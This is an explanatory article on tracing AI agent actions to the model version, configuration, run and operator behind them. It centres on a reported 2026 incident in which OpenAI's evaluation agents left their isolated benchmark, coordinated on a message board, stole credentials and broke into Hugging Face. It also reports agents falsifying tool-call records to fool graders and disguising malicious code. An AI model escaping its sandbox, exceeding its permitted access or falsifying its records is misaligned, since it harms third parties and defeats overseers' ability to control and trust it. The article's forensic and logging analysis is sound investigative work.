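# Tracing an AI agent's actions to the model version that produced them

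## What has to be identified when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and other software carries them out, often with no human approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, browse the web and administer servers. When an action does damage, whoever has to deal with it needs to know which version of which model produced the action, under what settings, in which run, and on whose behalf. Finding this out is called attribution, and it can be difficult. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not find signs of its own agents' involvement until after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

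### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and it turns input text into output text. To delete a file or send an email, it needs tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and this code "scaffolding". A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and permission to act.

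Suppose a user asks an agent why a website is slow. The scaffold combines its standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a list of available tools and any notes from earlier work into a text, which it sends to the model. The model returns a request to read the server's error file. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission, reads the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns an answer for the user. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe this kind of loop in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, their forensic study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the defining feature of an agent.

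Each action has two immediate sources, the model that proposed it and the scaffold that executed it, and either can be at fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

A scaffold can use more than one model. Ezell and colleagues mention systems in which one model writes responses and a second judges whether they are acceptable. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes several ways its coding agent, Claude Code, can mix models. In one mode, an Opus model plans the work and a Sonnet model executes it. The main agent can also start subagents to handle parts of a job, and these may run on a different model. If the chosen model is overloaded, Claude Code can try up to three substitutes and return to the original at the user's next message.

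Safety filters can also switch the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests they flagged. By November 2026, Claude Code still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. After such a switch, the main session stays on the substitute model until the user switches back. If the classifiers flag a subagent's request, the subagent can switch models without changing the main session's model. An investigator who knows only which model the user selected may therefore name the wrong one for much of the session.

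### The levels of attribution

The least specific answers name the developer (the organisation that trained the model) or the model family (the line of models a developer offers under a common name). These answers exclude less than one might expect, because nearly all of the 30 widely used agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies such as Perplexity and ServiceNow also sell agents, so an agent's maker is often not the developer of its model.

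A model version is a fixed set of trained weights that a developer offers or uses under a name. The developer also saves the weights at intervals during training. Each save is a checkpoint, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently.

A model's name is an unreliable guide to its version because many names are aliases, which a provider can point at different versions over time. On Anthropic's programming interface (API), `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated release of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which looks like the same kind of name, stands for one fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes confusing the two as a common misconception. The same alias can also point to different versions on different platforms. In November 2026, the alias `opus` in Claude Code led to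 Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry platform. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, offers "latest" aliases that move to each new release without any change in the customer's code. Sometimes the scaffold chooses the model. GitHub's draft *Model Alias Format Specification* (2026) describes how its agent software resolves aliases and fallbacks to a specific model. An investigator who has only an alias from a settings file can identify the version if they also know the provider, the date and often the release of the scaffold.

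The configuration is the system prompt, safety filters, tools and sampling settings that a version runs with. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each next word is. The configuration can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID, but warns that updates to its request router, classifiers and sampling logic occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. Two products can also share a model and differ in configuration. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners, has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted.

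A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task, and its transcript records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Thousands of runs can share the same version and configuration. Terminology varies a little between systems. In OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert found long-lived "sessions", each containing many runs, and each run had its own identifier.

Finally, there is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent attribution" as finding the operator, because the operator sets the agent's objectives, prompt and tools, and holds the account that a model provider can warn or suspend.

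A hypothetical case shows how much each answer leaves unresolved. An online shop pays a contractor to maintain its servers, and the contractor uses a system of three models. A large model from developer A plans the work, a smaller model from the same family carries it out, and a model from developer B reviews risky commands. One night the system deletes the shop's customer database.

| Level | What the investigator finds | What remains open |
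|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model from A sent the delete command | A offers several families |
| Family | It belongs to the family that the contractor uses | Planner and worker both belong to it |
| Version | It was the worker, in a version that A released that evening under the old alias | Whether the contractor's settings allowed deletions |
| Configuration | The system prompt allowed the deletion of "test" databases | Twelve workers were running with this prompt |
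| Run | The seventh worker sent the command, after the planner had told it to clear old copies | Whose account started the job |
| Operator | The job ran under the contractor's account | Whether the contractor or someone with a stolen key used it |

The rows don't have to be worked through in order. The shop knows from its invoices who the operator is before it knows anything about versions, and A could establish the version from its own records without learning what happened to the database. The middle column doesn't include B's model, although that model let the command pass.

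### Why the version matters

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, without changing the model's name, and it became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A complaint at the time that "GPT-4o flatters its users" was about that update, and a tester who examined an earlier version would have had trouble confirming it.

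Models in the same family can have larger differences in training. In its incident report, OpenAI insists that an internal model from the same family as its then forthcoming model Astra is distinct from Astra because the two had different post-training, the later stage of training "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". Safeguards can also differ between uses of the same model. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but the agents that used it in the Hugging Face attack ran it without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. Withdrawing the commercial product in response would have affected a configuration that had no part in the attack.

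A repair can also target the wrong component. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's account that a change to the system prompt was responsible, so new weights would have been the wrong remedy. There is some evidence that the parts of an agent around the model can matter more than the choice of model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues, covering 750 tasks, in which the agent's architecture had a larger effect on safety than the underlying model. Those tasks were for embodied agents, so the result may not carry over to an agent that administers servers.

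Administrators restrict models by name, and one name can match more than one version. In Claude Code's list of permitted models, the entry `claude-opus-5` also allows Opus 5.5 as soon as the software supports it, unless the administrator asks for exact matching. A company that examined Opus 5 after an incident and cleared it would, by default, also permit Opus 5.5 without having examined it.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to name the exact model and system version. Investigators could then group incidents that stem from the same system and reconstruct an incident on the system that produced it. They also ask developers to keep a change log for each new version, so an investigator can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

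### Which model, and why

Attribution establishes which version, configuration, run and operator an action came from, but establishing why the action happened requires a causal explanation. The seventh worker may have deleted the database because the planner's instruction was ambiguous, because the worker misread it, or because an attacker planted a false note in the system's memory. Operators who mistake attribution for a causal explanation may fix the wrong component. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment, a fault in the model's own goals, and notes that operators may then retrain a model when they should have quarantined the memory.

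Many authors use "attribution" to mean finding what caused an action, which is broader than identifying the model version that produced it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method for tracing an action to the policy behind it, to the source of a value the agent used, or to an earlier failure. In Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, the investigator first compiles the factual record, then uses "attribution analysis" to determine whether an action goes back to a user's request, a stored memory, a timer or the agent's own reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter, and treats a named "root cause" as only a summary until someone identifies the change of state behind it. Investigators usually need to identify the model version before they look for a cause, because rerunning the task on another version tests a different system.

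### Insiders and outsiders

How much an investigator can find out depends heavily on whether they work within the organisation that developed or deployed the agent. An insider has the organisation's records, while an outsider has only the traces the agent left behind: messages, network traffic, altered files and web pages.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigators by what they can examine. White-box investigators have the weights and training data, grey-box investigators have logs, prompts and tool records without the weights, and black-box investigators have only inputs and outputs. In the paper's example, a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence.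 The firm can use its own logs to show that a suspect document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour, and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator has transcripts and a reported version name, learns that the provider has since updated the model, and can conclude little about the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels rather than measuring them, but the firm's position is realistic, because an operator that rents its model can examine its own runs but not the weights.

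The regulator lacks what has been called "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version, configuration and surrounding data that produced it. This problem gets worse with time because the exact text that the model received disappears after the request unless someone logged it. The weights and training records last, but they usually stay with the developer.

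Chocron and colleagues describe the same split from the victim's side. If a badly configured price-checking agent overwhelms a web service, the service's operator can see the traffic but can't tell which account is behind it. The model's provider has the account and the model calls, but doesn't see the traffic. They grant that ordinary investigation, with subpoenas and the records of several companies, can solve a single case, but they worry about the number of cases. Insiders can also share their records with outsiders. OpenAI, for example, gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from the Hugging Face affair.

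Investigators on either side draw on four kinds of evidence. Inference logs record the input and output of each call to a model, and which model served it. Credentials, such as the secret keys that software uses to identify itself to a service, tie a call or an action to an account. Watermarks are statistical signals that a provider places in a model's output and that someone with the right key can detect. Fingerprints are patterns in a model's behaviour that distinguish it from other models. Investigators use them by comparing the unknown system with known ones.

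That comparison faces the open-set problem, in which the true source may be a model the investigator has no sample of. For example, the main actor in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had never offered to the public.

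## How did investigators establish which models attacked Hugging Face?

The attack began during OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI restarted these runs on 7 July 2026 and meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many agents had tasks that may have no solution, and some of these looked for help in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted and all the agents could reach. They left messages for one another there, on what the later reports call a message board, and reached the internet through the store. They expected Hugging Face to hold material about the test, such as earlier attempts or details of the scoring, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them took part in breaking into its servers. On 13 July Hugging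 Face knew that it had an intruder, but neither company knew the full sequence of events.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) draws on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company analysed the log with its own AI agents, reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It concluded that an autonomous agent framework had run the whole campaign and that the framework appeared to use a harness made for security research. It had not identified the model, which the disclosure describes as "still not known".

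The outside investigators could thus guess at the scaffold but did not identify the model. Command logs do not normally record which model wrote the commands, and the network traffic also helped little because the agents had sent much of it through other people's accounts and public web services. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system.

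The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at the company that had developed their models, and that company had reduced the models' safeguards. Hugging Face had considered two other explanations. Someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a hosted commercial model, or used an unrestricted open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Because of the open-set problem, Hugging Face could have compared the intruder's behaviour with every model on the market and still not found the main one.

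### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI reports that nothing at that point indicated a connection to Hugging Face.

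On 20 July, stolen credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents kept in an account on an outside storage service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) says his favourite detail of the affair is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for a revocation that had already happened.

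The three matches are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. Two unrelated thieves can steal the same credentials. A hostname leads to OpenAI's research environment, but an outside intruder there would have left the same trace. The storage account is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had found it by following the activity of its own agents. The matches identify the operator and an evaluation but not a model. OpenAI could then look up which models it had been running. OpenAI doesn't describe this step, which was presumably the easiest, since it had launched the runs and held their transcripts.

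OpenAI could already trace activity to an evaluation before the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks earlier, its responders had linked a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym evaluation and to an earlier message board in Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

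On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's users had waited five days for this answer, which Hugging Face probably could not have found from its own log.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI then invited METR, which evaluates the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, which METR had not seen beforehand. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The first of the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI was which models took part between 26 June and 13 July. METR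 accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text.

The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, which changed a good deal between visits. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, so any estimate of the mix of models based on them would have reflected its choice of search terms as much as the attack. On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, but it could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and found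 the writers of a quarter.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader and simpler search. It looked for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location followed by "zz", the two letters the agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,074 transcripts from HPIM, the highly-persistent internal model, and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier selection, which partly overlapped with this one, METR had about 1,300 transcripts.

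OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part.

### Tracing messages to runs

A set of transcripts found by text search may be incomplete, so METR repeated its test on the larger set. It drew another 100 messages, leaving out fragments of files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the run that had probably written the message but not the action itself, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. It could not trace the remaining message. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board.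 This slightly overstates what a sample of this size can show, because 99 matches out of 100 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share of anything from about 94.5% to almost 100%.

The test shows that models other than HPIM and Sol can have written a few per cent of the messages at most. If a third model had written a fifth of them, about twenty of the hundred messages tested would have had no writer in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, but only one had none. The transcripts alone can't show that only two models took part, because they all came from HPIM or Sol, and METR does not report whether OpenAI also searched those of the other models running ExploitGym that week. The test would not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, because METR traced messages and not the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log.

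Tracing also showed which agent was which. The agents made up their own names, often from the name of their task, so two agents with the same task could have very similar names. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent. With the larger set, it could confirm that a name usually belonged to a single run. On 13 July, one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By METR's count, there were 19 public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A valid signature tied a message to whoever held the key, but it gave no information about the model.

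The order of events was harder to recover because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the actions between them evenly. It tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR's times were accurate to within seconds for the ten at which an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between.

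These times make it possible to combine the two reports. METR describes how an agent called 38148c posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board at about 9:40 on 10 July, but doesn't name its model. OpenAI dates the same event to 9:41 and attributes it to the internal research model, without naming the agent. Together, the reports establish that 38148c was running on the internal research model, although they disagree about the number of credentials (METR has two, OpenAI fourteen). The first command that an agent executed on Hugging Face's servers, shortly after 16:00 on 11 July, is harder to attribute to a model. METR credits an agent called JAN183411, while OpenAI writes only "an agent". The model was almost certainly the internal one, since OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to it and describes Sol's use of the same method as a reproduction.

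### The shares of the two models

METR concluded that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of HPIM and about 5% of Sol. It cannot rule out that other models accounted for a small part of the activity.

The transcript counts give a different ratio, 90% to 10%, because they include every agent whose transcript matched the search for the message board, whether or not it went on to attack anyone. METR does not publish the calculation behind its percentages, but they are compatible with the counts. Five per cent of the 700 attackers is 35 Sol agents, or roughly three in ten of the Sol agents in the search results. The other 665 attackers are about six in ten of the HPIM agents. On these rounded figures, an HPIM agent that reached the board was about twice as likely as a Sol agent to join the attack. Neither report explains this difference in rates.

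Both ratios are based on the number of agents, not on what the agents did. OpenAI lists only a handful of actions by Sol agents against Hugging Face. One agent confirmed that exposed credentials worked, and it created a repository. Another ran code on a production server and obtained temporary credentials, but couldn't get much further with them. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. The internal model's agents took all the other actions that OpenAI attributes to a model, including stealing production credentials and accessing private source code. If METR had weighted the agents by the damage they did, Sol's share would probably have been below 5%.

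### How far the records can be trusted

METR checked whether its transcripts were complete, when things happened and whether agents had tampered with the record, but it describes no check of the model names. OpenAI had labelled each transcript as HPIM or Sol, and METR had no direct access to the systems behind those labels. Investigators might otherwise have given HPIM some of the same inputs and compared its behaviour with the transcripts, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, and OpenAI kept the weights, so someone could still make the comparison. Nothing in either report suggests that the names are wrong, but OpenAI had an interest in whether the agents ran on its internal model or on a product it was selling.

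Some activity is missing from the records. The agents' virtual computers occasionally reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript, and other transcripts seem to stop too early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, though METR's scans suggest that this was a small minority of the relevant traffic. The missing records could include a few agents running a third model, but the gaps are too small to turn a 95% share into a minority.

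METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had falsified the record of a tool call. One shows a simple test command with a result that the command could not have produced. All the falsifications were small, obvious trials by agents that expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and were looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it acknowledges that successful falsification might be undetectable from the transcript. Its search also missed at least one case that it knew of from elsewhere.

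OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system had saved it, or if its monitors use a different log, but neither report makes this clear. The false results do limited damage to attribution. A false entry misrepresents what a run did and could hide that it took part in the attack, but METR reports no sign that an agent changed the name of the model it was running on. However, agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, which METR did not examine, and a log that the agents could not reach would have removed the doubt.

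The last difficulty is that METR left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the Sol agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

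Some of these findings depend on Sol's judgement more than others. The 1,074 and 122 transcripts come from a text search, which involves no judgement, and anyone with access can check a traced message by opening the transcript at the right place. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on Sol's classification of what each agent was doing. If the 95% and 5% rest on the same classification, as they probably do, Sol helped determine how much of the attack was attributed to it. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful check. Hugging Face had analysed its log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, but it chose that model because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data.

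### The tested Sol and the public Sol

METR notes that the tested Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, which is a variant trained to comply with any request. But OpenAI lists several differences between the tested Sol and the public one besides the missing cyber classifiers. The tested agents had a short, generic system prompt instead of the ones that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex use. They ran without auto-review, a Codex option that has a second model check risky actions before the scaffold carries them out. Some were also allowed far more reasoning than any customer can buy, and OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

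These settings seem to make a very large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, and preliminary experiments with Codex gave a similar result. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and does not specify which model it used, so they are weak evidence about Sol in particular. METR thought the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this.

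The model GPT-5.6 Sol did therefore attack Hugging Face, but saying so without qualification is misleading about the product. It is less certain that customers were using the same version of the model. METR treats the tested and public Sol as the same model, but neither report gives a dated version or any other identifier for the weights. OpenAI's first announcement said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", which might refer only to the missing classifiers or mean that the model itself was less inclined to refuse. The name "Sol" also covers the model METR used for its analysis, which ran without cyber classifiers, and a "rail-free" variant that OpenAI provided for some of the work.

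### One internal model or several?

The internal model has no public name, and the documents describe it in at least five ways. One description comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report.

| Date | Document | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's first announcement | "an even more capable pre-release model" |
| 28 July | OpenAI's update to the announcement | "internal-only research prototype" |
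| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | "internal-only research model" |
| 26 August | OpenAI's blog post | "Internal Model 1 (IM1)" |
| 26 August | METR's report | "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM) |

The first two names certainly refer to the same model, because OpenAI equated them in its update. The change of wording mattered because "pre-release" suggests a product that will be released to customers, and OpenAI now stated that it had never intended to release the model. METR points out that HPIM is OpenAI's own term, and the technical report also describes a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The blog post and the technical report both compare the model with Sol in scale and describe it as playing the leading part in the attack. All five names very likely refer to one model, but no document lists them together or links them to an identifier.

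The published evidence identifies a model but not a specific set of weights, and one model can have several versions. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of a "family" of internal research models, and that on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from this family, which had seen little use. It also stopped work on models derived from the main one. It is not public how many of these checkpoints took part in the July tests. METR writes about HPIM as a single model throughout, which may be correct.

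The model names also don't apply to the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes two separate sets of actions on that day. In one, agents running on "a different internal-only model", the one from Astra's family, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. In the other, agents broke out of Artifactory onto the machine running it, but OpenAI doesn't name their model. METR can't identify it either, because its investigation stopped at 13 July.

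## What must an inference log contain to identify the version?

OpenAI and METR named the models in the Hugging Face attack but published no identifier for the models' weights. An inference log, the record of calls to a model, can supply one if someone set it up in advance to record the right fields. The operator's software can log what it sent to the model, what came back, and which run and tools were involved. The provider can log which servers and weights handled the call, but the operator learns this only if the provider reports it.

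### The fields of one model call

| Field | What it settles | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | What the scaffold asked for | Whether the operator or the provider chose the model that answered |
| Model served | Which version answered, if the name is a fixed one | Which version stood behind an alias or replaced the requested model |
| Weights hash | Exactly which weights ran | Whether the name still stood for the same weights |
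| Backend identifier | Whether two calls met the same server setup | Whether a change on the provider's side altered the behaviour |
| Assembled prompt | Everything the model had to go on | Where a harmful instruction came from |
| Sampling settings | How much chance went into the output | Whether a rerun differs because of its settings |
| Scaffold version | Which software built the prompt and executed the action | Whether a software update caused the problem |
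| Tool definitions | What the model could do, and how the scaffold described it | Whether the model misused a tool or had a wrong description of it |
| Safety-filter state | Which filters ran and what they blocked | Whether a safeguard failed or was off |
| Run and trace identifiers | Which run and which call an action belongs to | Which of several agents acted |
| Time | The order of events, and what an alias meant at that moment | Which of two successive versions was in use |

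The served model is the most useful of these for identifying the version, but the main industry convention doesn't require logs to include it. That convention is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software makers common names for the things they log. It requires each entry for a call to an AI model to state the type of operation, the provider and, if available, the requested model. It recommends recording the served model, the response's identifier and most sampling settings, but doesn't require them. It recommends against recording prompts, outputs and tool definitions by default, because they are large and often sensitive.

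Even the provider's name can be misleading, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and logging software may enter "openai" for a model that someone else hosts. The convention was also still in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models. Logging software that adopted an early draft is supposed to keep the old field names until the operator switches to the new ones, so two components of one agent can log the same fact under different names.

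A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file produces a different string. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can hash the weights before loading them, though OpenTelemetry's list has no field for such a hash. A customer of a hosted model can't hash the weights and has to rely on a promise like Anthropic's that a model ID stands for fixed weights.

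Some providers also return an identifier for the system that runs the weights. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, provides a `system_fingerprint` field that helps users notice backend changes. It recommends monitoring this field because a repeated call can give a different answer even with the same settings and the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices.

An investigator can't always rebuild the prompt from the transcript. Long-running agents often replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, and OpenAI's Agents API now does this in the background by default. Developers can also replace an agent's whole tool list mid-session, so a list saved at the start may not be the one the model had when it acted.

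The log should record the system prompt version in its own entry. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day could easily have blamed the new model for the drop. With the prompt version in the log, the user could have compared the two models under the same prompt.

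An inference log must record whether safety classifiers were turned on. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response gives a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Otherwise it gives no category, whether the classifier approved the request or never ran. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without classifiers, and a log of refusals alone would not have distinguished this from running with classifiers that missed everything.

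### When the served model differs from the requested one

A provider can change which model a name refers to. According to Google's change notes for its Gemini API, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A provider can also redirect a name that looks fixed. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

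The response doesn't always reveal when an alias has switched to a different model. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says the model-version field simply repeated the alias. On the separate Gemini API, the metadata names a specific model, according to a reply in another thread, *Inconsistent Model Name*. To identify the model on Vertex AI, the customer sent seven prompts to the alias and to two known models, with the randomness setting at zero. The alias's answers exactly matched those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on five prompts and those of the Gemini 3 preview on four, and the customer concluded that the alias led to a third model. The test doesn't establish this, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at this setting, and the customer didn't report comparing a model with itself.

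Fallback to another model is harder to log correctly. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have the API retry a declined request on a different model. Suppose a scaffold requests Claude Fable 5, a classifier declines the request, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The response names Opus 4.8 in its main `model` field, marks the switch in the content, and lists both attempts in the usage record.

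When a response is streamed, the classifier can also intervene partway through, after the opening event has named Fable 5. Opus 4.8 then continues from the unfinished text, so software that copies the name from the opening event wrongly attributes the whole response to Fable 5. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8. Those responses have no handover mark, because no classifier declined anything, but their `model` field and usage record are still correct.

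An investigator can't reliably work out later which model was substituted, because Anthropic lets developers leave that choice to the API and doesn't include the default substitutes in its public model listing. The platform also affects whether a substitute is used at all. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model served each answer, but according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The same test can therefore end with an answer from Opus 4.8 on one platform and a refusal on another.

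Providers may also release a new version to only some users at first, and there is little public evidence of how they name versions during such a staged rollout. eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* discusses a leaked internal identifier containing "gpt-5.4", "ab" and "arm1". eWeek took "ab" to mean a test in which two groups of users get different versions, and "arm1" to mean a type of server, though "arm" is also the usual word for a group in such a test. These readings are guesses, but the identifier suggests that OpenAI distinguishes deployments in more detail than its public model names do.

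Misrouting can make a log misleading even when the model name is right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for several days, and a compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms varied between them, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

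InfoQ does not report that any request reached another model's weights. A customer who compared good and bad answers from Sonnet 4 would probably have found the same model name on both. An identifier for the server or backend could have distinguished them.

A correct name can also hide where a model came from. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users noticed references to Kimi, whereas The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi's employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that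 Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued Kimi K2.5's training, mostly on code.

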